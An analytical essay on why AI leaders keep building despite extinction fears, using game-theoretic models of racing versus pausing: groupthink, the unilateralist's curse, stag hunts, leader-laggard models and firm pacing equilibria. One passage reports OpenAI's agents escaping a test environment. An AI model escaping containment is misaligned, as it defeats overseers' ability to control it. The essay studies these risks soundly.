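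As British prime minister, Rishi Sunak said in October 2023 that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but added that people need not lose sleep over it. Donald Trump has hosted the signing of an AI safety pact at the White House and ordered that AI be renamed "superintelligence", as Stanciuc notes, but neither act shows whether he thinks AI could kill him.

Some heads of state seem interested in living much longer. In September 2025, a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin, both 72, discussing organ transplants. Xi remarked that some people predict lifespans of 150 years this century. This was small talk, but it suggests that the hope of a longer life extends beyond Silicon Valley.

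### Why people who fear AI go on building it

Yudkowsky and Soares call the contest to build superintelligence a "death race" and ask why anyone takes part. They think incentives explain some of what the labs do, but probably not most of it. A cynic would say that an engineer may believe AI will probably kill everyone but that quitting would not change this, so they might as well enjoy the salary, the respect and a small chance of sharing enormous power.

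They put more weight on ordinary human failings. One is getting used to risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually swap estimates of catastrophe in the double digits. Another is the optimism of founders who have never tried anything like this before and are attached to a pet solution. (The bridge comparison isn't quite fair, because people who don't cross a bridge are safe, whereas Bostrom's patient dies without the operation. But it does show how unusual the field's habits are.)

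Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many AI leaders don't feel what they say. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can all differ. Before OpenAI existed, Altman said that AI would probably destroy the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". The two hear no grief or horror in that sentence and doubt that he was picturing his friends dead. But people joke about things that terrify them, so their tone proves little. What finally alarms them is a better sign. Altman had known the arguments for a decade, yet according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he described the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment as the company's biggest single wake-up call. That fits someone who understood the danger only in the abstract, though the escape was also new evidence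 that would have made even a perfectly rational person more worried.

The reason leaders give most readily for building AI is that a rival would do worse. Amodei writes that not building it might leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Yudkowsky and Soares object that OpenAI's founders did not mention China when they started, and that anyone who feared both building AI and leaving it to a rival would at least raise the idea of a treaty. That was a fair test in 2025, and some leaders have since partly passed it. Altman now says that the US and China should cooperate on safety rules, and Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments.

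Researchers often have a similar reason for staying. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh applies economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". People who leave can speak freely, but they lose the access and influence they would have kept by staying. She adds that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether they are motivated by principle or a wish for absolution.

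Others expect large personal gains. Money probably matters less to Altman than to most founders, since he says he has no direct equity in OpenAI, though he told Vanity Fair he wished he had taken some. He has invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten years to healthy human life. Medical progress is personal to Amodei too, because of his father's death and his own cancer. But he, Altman and Zuckerberg are in their early forties, and a healthy person of that age gains little expected lifespan by rushing AI development. Status, power or concern for patients dying now would explain any hurry better than their own survival.

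Musk has given a motive that the usual arguments about risk barely address. In June 2025 he said that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Even if the outcome was bad for humanity, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". A year later he told The Economist that people can be sad about the acceleration of AI "or join the club", as The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports. Asked in September about AI ending humanity, he replied that we will all die one day anyway (Topçu, 2026, *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması*).

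A few people think it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Musk says the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, given that humans replaced earlier species. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such people wrongly assume greater intelligence brings greater goodness. Someone who sincerely accepts humanity's replacement may not be moved by the prospect of their own death.

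These motives can coexist in one person, but they predict different behavior.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They do not feel what they say | An accident changes their conduct more than years of argument did | They made costly plans around the danger before any accident |
| They think a rival would be worse | They support enforceable limits that bind them as well as the rival | They oppose every such limit, or were racing before the rival appeared |
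| They expect wealth, rank or longer life | They accept delays that protect their stake and resist those that don't | They give up the stake and carry on building |
| They want to be present | They will slow down if they can stay involved, but not if they must leave | They step aside to reduce the risk |
| They accept replacement by AI | They stay calm about extinction even when they have nothing to gain | They go to great lengths to protect their own lives |

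### How denial spreads through a group

Some people in the industry reject the danger altogether. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has repeatedly dismissed AI doomsday talk and treats safety as an engineering problem, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). He may be right, but *Groupthink* (2013), by the economist Roland Bénabou, shows how a group of intelligent people could convince themselves that a real danger didn't exist.

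In his model, people care about how they feel while anticipating the future, as well as how it turns out. Hope is pleasant and dread is painful, so a person who gets bad news may be tempted to ignore it. If they do, they act on a false belief.

Suppose ten partners in a project all see evidence that it is unsound. Each partner who pushes on anyway takes one unit from everybody, including themselves, but would add one unit for everybody if the project were sound. Pushing on requires one unit of effort, and suppressing the evidence requires two. Looking forward to an outcome, or dreading it, affects a partner 30% as much as the outcome itself. Each partner decides without knowing what the others have decided.

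If the other nine face the facts and stop, a partner who also faces them gets 0. A partner in denial believes that all ten will push on and earn ten units each, which feels like a gain of 3. But they lose 3 through effort and self-deception and then 1 more on the project, so they end up at −1, which is worse than if they had faced the facts.

If the other nine are in denial, a partner who faces the facts loses 9 whatever they do, and another 2.7 from dreading it, for a total of −11.7. A partner who joins in the denial loses 10, plus the same 3 from effort and self-deception, but gains 3 from false hope. The total is −10, so denial is now the better choice.

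The same person with the same evidence is more likely to deny the truth when others deny it. Their denial makes the truth more painful, because it means they will go on doing damage that a realist can foresee but can't prevent. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". Denial spreads this way only if the others' mistakes are harmful. If their misplaced enthusiasm still did everyone some good, the truth would be easier to bear. In a hierarchy, denial tends to pass from leaders to their subordinates, because the subordinates' fate depends heavily on what the leaders do.

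An AI researcher who thinks that no lab will ever stop is like the partner surrounded by deniers. If the model applies, people should find the danger easier to admit once a joint slowdown looks possible. Altman supported pacing on the same day that Amodei called for it, which is consistent with this prediction but could also be ordinary public relations. The model does not explain why Musk talks openly about a 20% risk yet keeps developing AI.

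### The most optimistic developer builds

Even if nobody deceives themselves, the people who build a dangerous technology are likely to be those who most underestimate its danger. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in their 2016 paper *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises whenever any one of several people could take an action alone that affects everybody.

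Suppose ten developers are deciding whether to build a system with a true extinction risk of 30%. Each makes an honest, independent estimate that is right on average but typically off by about 10 percentage points (normally distributed with that standard deviation), and each will build only if their estimate is below 20%. Any one developer has a 16% chance of underestimating the risk that much, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 15%, half the true risk. So one developer can still go ahead even when the group's estimates are right on average.

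If six of the ten had to agree before anyone could build, the chance of building would fall to about 0.2%. A selfish developer should want some correction of this kind, since their own mistake could kill them. Someone who estimates the risk at 15% and learns that the other nine estimates average 32% should raise their own to about 30%, unless they have reason to think they know more than the others.

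Real developers share methods, read each other's research and hire each other's staff, so their errors overlap and the effect is weaker than in the example. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance that anyone builds would drop back to 16%. Still, the early history of the field fits the pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people in 2015 worried that aligning superintelligence would be difficult in the way that launching rockets is. They add that "None of them founded OpenAI". Selection can also favor developers who tolerate more risk. Ten developers who all put the danger at 20% may differ in how much danger they will accept, and the one who accepts the most will build first.

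### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspect that AI leaders talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Musk told a conference in September 2026 that it was absurd for people at OpenAI and Anthropic to speak of a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they wanted. Shendruk argues that such percentages have no data behind them and make a guess sound authoritative. Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

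In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chief executive's motives have no bearing on how a superintelligence would behave. People with nothing to sell were giving the same warning before these companies existed. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against scaling up AI systems. Altman concedes that some people use the risk as an excuse to concentrate power, but says this doesn't mean there is no risk.

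Yudkowsky and Soares add that the labs often play down the danger. They point out that Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, but listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation when he addressed Congress in 2023. The contrast is slightly overstated, since Altman also said on the day of that hearing that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

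These replies are strong on whether the danger is real but weaker on whether the leaders believe in it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suspect that in 2015 talk of the end of the world helped some executives raise tens of millions of dollars from funders who believed it more sincerely than the executives did. A warning is better evidence of belief when it goes against the speaker's interests. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) reports that Altman called a stock market listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not happen until 2027. The delay could be a sacrifice, although companies postpone listings for many reasons. Sworn testimony and securities filings are more useful than interviews because people who exaggerate or hide the danger under oath or in a filing may face legal penalties.

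## Allowing for a rival: when pausing pays for both sides

People who fear AI often keep building it because they expect a rival to build it if they stop. Most of them treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. They may be right, but the fact that everyone is racing doesn't prove that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma.

In April 2026 Katja Grace compared AI development to cities racing to drag Trojan horses through their own gates. Each city wants its horse inside before its enemies get theirs in, but each horse might hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so whether a city gains by winning depends on what is in its horse. Grace thinks this matters because people use the race to excuse putting others at risk and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if going fast is the best selfish strategy.

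### How likely catastrophe must be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely loss of control must be before a side should choose not to build superintelligence. If neither side builds it, both get 0. Whoever builds it first loses control of it with probability *p*, in which case both sides lose *D*. Otherwise, the winner takes *W* from the loser. If both sides build, each has an even chance of being first. These are the payoffs for one side, A:

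| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −(1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D* |
| **A builds** | (1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D* | −*p* × *D* |

*W* drops out of the bottom right cell because A is as likely to lose it as to gain it.

If B pauses, A should pause too whenever building alone has a payoff below 0. That happens when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

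B faces the same choice, so mutual pausing is an equilibrium above this threshold. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

Suppose winning has a payoff of 10 and doom has a payoff of −90. At a 5% risk of doom, building alone has an expected payoff of 5, so A builds even if B pauses, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, building alone has an expected payoff of −10, so A would rather pause if B does.

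The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement. Ash argued that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can build them without firing them. If the safety movement is right, building a superintelligence is the same as firing it, so a country that holds back has no way to retaliate. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if p(doom) is "well north of 50%". But that threshold is right only for someone who would accept a coin flip between winning the race and everyone dying, and most people would want much better odds.

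Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, which is enough to favor a mutual pause if doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If Amodei's own chance of dying is only 5%, however, doom has to be more than 19 times as bad.

### How sure each side must be of the other

Ash is right that a side which holds back alone is at a disadvantage. If B builds, the risk of catastrophe is *p* whatever A does, because B creates the danger by itself. Building too raises A's payoff by (1 − *p*) × *W*, since A then has an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat. This is a gain unless catastrophe is certain. Under Grace's 2022 rules, joining in stopped being worthwhile at 90%, but only because racing itself lowered the payoff. Above the threshold, the game is therefore a stag hunt.

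With the payoffs above, A should pause even if it isn't certain that B will, as long as it thinks the probability of B pausing is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W* / (*p* × *D*).

| Risk of catastrophe | Doom as bad as winning is good | Doom 9 times as bad | Doom 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never pause | Never pause | 19% |
| 20% | Never pause | 44% | 4% |
| 60% | 67% | 7% | Under 1% |

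Katzke and Futerman argue that imperfect inspections can be enough for a treaty in a stag hunt, because a state has no reason to cheat unless it thinks the other is cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would cheat whenever it could get away with it, so inspectors would have to catch nearly all cheating.

They also show how a state that badly wants to survive might still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. The United States will then build, because that carries the lower risk. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would reverse the choice, even if it left some room for cheating.

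### How the models developed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of this race, assumed that nobody would pause. In the model, several teams each have some ability and choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score (ability minus precautions) builds the first AI. That AI is safe if the team took every precaution and certain to cause a disaster if it took none. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

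The paper's strangest finding is that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the gap in ability between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows any team's ability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
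|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team's ability is known, a leader with a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 leaves it with only a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. A team that knows no one's ability can't tell whether the race is close, so dropping precautions seems less worthwhile.

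The harm in this model comes from knowing how capable a rival is. The model doesn't include a pause, so its result is not an argument against inspections that check whether a rival is keeping to one. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build. An inspector who could confirm that a lab had stopped training, without revealing how good its AI systems were, would give both sides what they need.

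The model does include one selfish reason to be careful. Unless enmity is at its maximum, a team would rather lose to a rival who succeeds than suffer a disaster, and the race becomes safer as enmity falls.

Katzke and Futerman ask in their 2024 paper whether states should race to build superintelligence. They start from two beliefs held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any other military and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival that saw itself losing would have a reason to attack the leader's data centers before the system was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it.

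Even a controlled system would give the few people running it power over everybody else in their own country and make a coup much easier. A minister who helps the country win might lose power to whoever runs the project, so winning may be worth less to the minister than to the state. If this risk and the risk of war together halve the value of winning, a threshold of 10% drops to about 5%.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating by spending less on safety. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first, but if either country does it, both suffer a shared harm. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and accelerating alone raises the chance of being first from 50%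 to 70%. The gain from accelerating is then 20% of the 60-point difference, or 12. If the expected harm to each country is below 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is above 12, both can settle on the normal pace without either having to stop. For a catastrophe that would do 1,000 in harm to each country, a risk above 1.2% is enough.

Despite its title, the RAND report finds a prisoner's dilemma only when the first-mover advantage is large compared with the danger. The choice it models is also closer to what Amodei means by pacing than to a moratorium. A country that slows down still has a good chance of being first, so it gives up much less than the full value of winning. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could also create conditions for cooperation.

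### A leader and a laggard

Real rivals are rarely level. Roussel and colleagues let one state lead the other and ask when each would pause. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far ahead the leader is in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where coming second is as good as coming first, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI is measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. It can be much higher than 1.
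- Technological uncertainty is meant to capture doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas somebody always wins, and this variable works more like luck, making a given lead less decisive.

A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that races moves faster but runs a 15% risk if it wins. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys in which experts' median estimates of the chance of extinction are around 5%, but they give a higher chance to some kind of catastrophe.

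The results fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each will pause if the other does, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing reassurance. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table applies the paper's formulas to five cases and gives the borders between worlds as levels of harm from uncontrolled AI.

| Case | Both race | Middle range | Both pause |
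|---|---|---|---|
| Level, winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: Trust | Above 8.9 |
| Same, but higher uncertainty (0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2: Trust | Above 2.2 |
| Same as the first, but winner's advantage of 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9: Trust | Above 5.9 |
| Same as the first, but leader has a 73% chance if both pause | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: Trust | Above 4.3 |
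| Same as the first, but leader has an 88% chance if both pause | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: Subversion | Above 3.6 |

Uncertainty favors pausing because it makes cutting corners less effective. When two evenly matched states face low uncertainty, racing against a rival who pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. With higher uncertainty, the chance rises only to 68%. A smaller winner's advantage also favors pausing, because there is less to gain by racing.

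A small lead can make a pause harder to agree on. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2, two evenly matched states can settle on a joint pause. But if one state is slightly behind, it will race whether or not the leader pauses, and the leader will then race too.

When one state has a large lead, the two states want different things. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and catastrophe again means a loss of 2. By racing against a paused leader, the laggard raises its own chance from 12% to 38%. It wins unsafely in 15% of those cases, so the added risk of catastrophe is under 6%, which a desperate state might well accept. The leader could restore its 88% chance by racing too, but the risk of catastrophe would rise to 15%, so it does better to keep pausing and accept a 62% chance of winning.

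Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has used a similar idea to argue for racing. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts, he wanted the United States to build a healthy lead in AI and then "cash in" part of it for safety work. Roussel and colleagues' model partly supports him, since a state far enough ahead has room to slow down. But the laggard may use the slowdown to catch up, and the leader has to want safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign that the Trump administration wants it.

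If racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, states find it easier to agree to pause together but harder to pause alone. Level states in the first case can agree to pause once the loss from catastrophe exceeds 0.6. But neither will pause while the other races unless that loss exceeds about 21, because in this model dropping more precautions also brings more speed.

The paper presents its results as support for a moratorium, but in its mutual pause both states take full precautions and one eventually wins safely, rather than both halting permanently. A state agrees to pause so readily partly because it keeps its chance of coming first. The model is therefore better evidence for careful, slower development than for a ban. It also assumes that enough care can remove the danger entirely, which anyone who thinks, as Miotti does, that no technical solution is in sight has reason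 to reject.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their plain-language account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth it. In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to saying the winner's advantage is 1.

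### Whether a second developer adds danger

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because whoever builds superintelligence first can stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Under this assumption, A doesn't add to the risk by joining a race. If the slower side finishes its system anyway, and that system can also kill everyone, joining becomes much less attractive.

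Suppose each system independently has the same chance *p* of causing doom. A should then stay out of the race, even if B is racing, when *p* is greater than *W* / *D*. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that limit is about 11%. A mutual pause is worthwhile above 10%, so the stag hunt, in which each side should pause only if the other does, covers only the range between 10% and 11%. A player who puts the risk higher than that should stop without any assurance that the other will. If a safe winner would stop the second system three times out of four, the limit rises to 44%.

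These figures probably exaggerate the added danger. Labs use similar methods, so if one lab's system is safe, another's is more likely to be safe too. Still, a developer who says "they'll build it anyway" should be asked whether a second attempt adds no risk, because any added risk is a selfish reason to stay out.

### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Suppose both sides consider doom nine times as bad as winning is good, but A puts the risk of doom at 30% and B puts it at 5%. B's estimate is below the 10% threshold, so B will build regardless of what A does. A's estimate is far above the threshold, but A's best reply to B's building is to build too, so the more optimistic side's estimate leads both to build.

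A frightened side therefore has a selfish reason to share its evidence of danger with its rival, even evidence it would normally keep secret. It also has to show that it is frightened, because if both sides put the risk at 20% but each believes the other puts it at 5%, each will expect the other to build.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) is pessimistic about how such beliefs might change. When countries overfish, fish stocks visibly shrink, and so does the reward for cheating. A lead in AI doesn't lose its value this way, and failures inside a lab can stay hidden. The post therefore describes AI as a permanent prisoner's dilemma unless developers come to believe that racing would make them lose control of what they build. The prize for racing alone would then disappear, which in the terms used above means that *p* has passed the threshold. The disagreement is about whether anything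 will convince both sides of that before they build.

### What losing would cost

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Even someone who feels that way about a rival's victory can prefer a mutual pause to a race if the risk is high enough. The level of risk that justifies a mutual pause does not depend on how bad losing would be, because nobody loses if nobody builds. However, how bad losing would be does affect how much each side must trust the other.

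Suppose building carries a 20% risk of doom, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is no worse for A than nobody building, A should pause when it is at least 29% confident that B will pause too. That threshold rises to 44% if losing is as bad as winning is good, and to 80% if losing is as bad as doom.

By this reasoning, company heads should find it easier to pause than governments do. If Google beats OpenAI, Sam Altman loses money and rank, but probably not his life or freedom. A commenter on the August post noted that most of a loser's values would survive if the winner shared them. For a general who expects foreign conquest, losing could be almost as bad as doom.

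If each side would gain more by winning than it would lose by being beaten, both sides might not want a pause when the risk is low. Suppose again that losing is no worse than nobody building, and that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. When the risk is below about 5%, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, which is the Deadlock described earlier.

### Whether the prospect of a very long life changes the answer

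The same commenter objected that the harm from doom might not be so much larger than the benefit of winning. For an individual, superintelligence could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. That makes *W* enormous, while *D* is only the years the person has left.

The objection is valid against a permanent pause. The 60-year-old in the earlier calculation gains 1,375 years of life from winning and loses 25 from doom, so a permanent pause is in their interest only if the probability of doom is above about 98%.

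She can still have the long life after a temporary pause, so the threshold is much lower. Suppose both sides wait a year, she has a 1% chance of dying during it, and the risk at launch falls from 20% to 15%. She should then build during that year only if the risk is below about 16%, so at 20% she should wait if her rival does.

The hope of living longer is also a weak reason to insist on being first. A new cure could reach people in the losing country or customers of the losing company, as cures usually do. Someone who expects to get the cure whoever wins doesn't need to race for it, and any danger a second racer adds is a reason to stay out. That hope is a stronger reason to race for someone who thinks the winner would withhold treatment from enemies.

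The post's author doubts that officials consider life extension when they make decisions about AI, though he allows that company heads might. The commenter expects both groups to start taking life extension seriously at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously, so persuading a minister that superintelligence could kill him may also persuade him that it could save his life.

### More than two players

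All the two-player results get worse as more developers join. With one rival who is 90% likely to pause, the chance that nobody else builds is 90%. With five such rivals acting independently it is 59%, and with ten it is 35%. Suppose the risk of doom is 20%, losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as losing. A developer should then still pause with five rivals, but not with ten.

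A 2020 study cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier today. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model on the grounds that so few states have the necessary computers and talent. This defense weakens if superintelligence becomes cheaper to build.

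### Whether China is running the same race

A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* objected that the United States is racing mostly against itself, because China wants cheap models throughout its economy and robots in its factories more than it wants superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues also note evidence that China may be focusing more on adoption than on the most advanced models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, finds that China's public statements and actions don't obviously suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States are almost entirely responsible for creating and spreading the story that China is in such a race.

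There is evidence on the other side. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Public statements also would not reveal a secret government program.

If the objection is right, it strengthens the selfish case for an American pause. The United States would face a rival that isn't building superintelligence, and its best response would be to pause once the risk is above the threshold. China would also give up less by agreeing to a limit, since it could go on spreading ordinary AI through its economy. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China could feel compelled to join the race if it believes the United States is racing. American leaders who race because they mistakenly think China is racing could therefore cause China to start.

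## Allowing for hidden progress and repeated choices

In the games so far, each side chooses once. Real companies can change speed every month and react to what a rival does, though they may find out late. Both the repeated choices and the delay affect what a selfish firm should do.

In an invented example, two firms share a market. If both pause, each earns 10 a year forever. If one races alone, it earns 14 a year and the other earns 6. If both race, neither gets ahead and each earns 10. While either firm races, there is a 5% chance each year of a disaster that ruins both. The value of a steady income is the yearly amount divided by the sum of the firm's discount rate (how much less it values profits for each year it has to wait) and the yearly chance of ruin.

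| | Yearly profit | Yearly chance of ruin | Value at a 10% discount rate | Value at a 20% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10 | 0% | 100 | 50 |
| Firm races alone | 14 | 5% | 93 | 56 |
| Firm pauses, rival races | 6 | 5% | 40 | 24 |
| Both race | 10 | 5% | 67 | 40 |

With a 10% discount rate, the game is a stag hunt, since each firm does best to copy its rival. At 20%, racing alone is worth more than a joint pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The danger is the same in both cases, but the firms are less patient in the second. The game changes from one type to the other at a discount rate of 12.5%.

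Repeated choices can give even the impatient firms a reason to keep a joint pause. A firm that breaks the pause earns 14 only until its rival notices and starts racing too. Cheating is worth less than the 50 the firm gets by continuing to pause if the rival would notice within about four years, and more if the rival would take longer.

### When firms slow down without government

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze a much fuller version of this game in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They ask when two firms that care only about profit will keep AI development to a safe pace without government intervention. Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and can change it at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that safety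 threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as capabilities move further past it.

Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's full-speed progress raises its own profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. The main theorem compares the yearly danger from racing with two cutoffs:

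- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Suppose a firm's progress raises its own profits at 60% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 50%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If the danger is constant beyond the safety threshold, its cutoffs are 5% and 30% a year. With a danger of 8% a year, the firms could end up either racing or pacing, and both would prefer pacing.

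The lower cutoff depends on *α* − *β*, a firm's gain when both race, rather than on the much larger *α*, its gain from racing alone. This is because a rival who sees the race begin can join it at once, so neither firm expects to get far ahead. One strategy that supports pacing is to keep to the safe speed until the other firm departs from it, then race forever. This threat is believable in the middle range because racing is the best response to a rival who races.

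In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is ahead slows down while the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and then both pace. The leader will give up its lead only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the follower keeps racing instead, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

Greater danger and faster safety research both favor pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety research encourages pacing, by letting firms grow faster while staying safe, more than it encourages racing by making it less dangerous. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 12%.

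Patience helps if the danger grows during the race, because patient firms give more weight to the worse years ahead. If the danger is constant, patience makes no difference to the cutoffs. (It mattered in the invented example because racing there brought a one-time jump in profit, which an impatient firm values more than its distant future.)

These results assume that both firms know how dangerous racing is and agree about it. In practice, company heads disagree widely about the danger, and a firm that thinks it is below the lower cutoff will not pace, no matter what its rival threatens.

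### When it is too late to pause

In the same model, two evenly matched firms pause if they are slightly beyond the safety threshold but race if they are far beyond it. During a pause, the firms still face the danger from existing systems until safety research catches up, and their profits don't grow while they wait.

In the example, where the danger is 8% a year and the discount rate is 12%, the firms should pause if safety research would catch up within about three years. If it would take longer, they do better to race, even though both would have chosen to pace if they had started at the threshold. An appeal to profit-seeking firms may therefore work early but fail later, when the danger is more obvious.

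An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), describes a similar "nothing left to lose" effect. Suppose each further year of development adds 5 percentage points to a permanent yearly chance of disaster. For a firm with a 10% discount rate that already faces a 5% yearly chance of disaster, continuing lowers the value of its future at a rate of about 33% a year. If the firm already faces a 40% chance, the rate is only 10%, because it has much less future to protect. If continuing also made profits grow 20% a year, the firm would stop when the existing chance was 5% but carry on when it was 40%.

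### What hidden progress changes

Companies often use AI systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see how far a company has got. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until the firm releases its system. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead once both are racing.

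The maximum delay that pacing can withstand depends on how great the danger is. These figures come from applying the paper's formula to the same example, with a 12% discount rate.

| Yearly danger from racing | Longest hidden period that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | About 6 months |
| 8% | About 18 months |
| 10% | About 29 months |

If the danger is high enough (above 30% a year here), pacing can survive any delay. If it is below 5%, the firms would rather race, so even perfect openness would not help. Openness therefore matters most between these levels, where firms are worried enough to want restraint but not enough to slow down without seeing what their rivals are doing. Embedded evaluators could help in that range by letting firms see each other's progress before release.

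Firms can also fail to notice that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* studies this problem, assuming that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from developing AI further, so the danger ends once both firms stop. The paper opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that it would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

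If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the danger of continuing outweighs what a firm would gain by advancing after its rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too.

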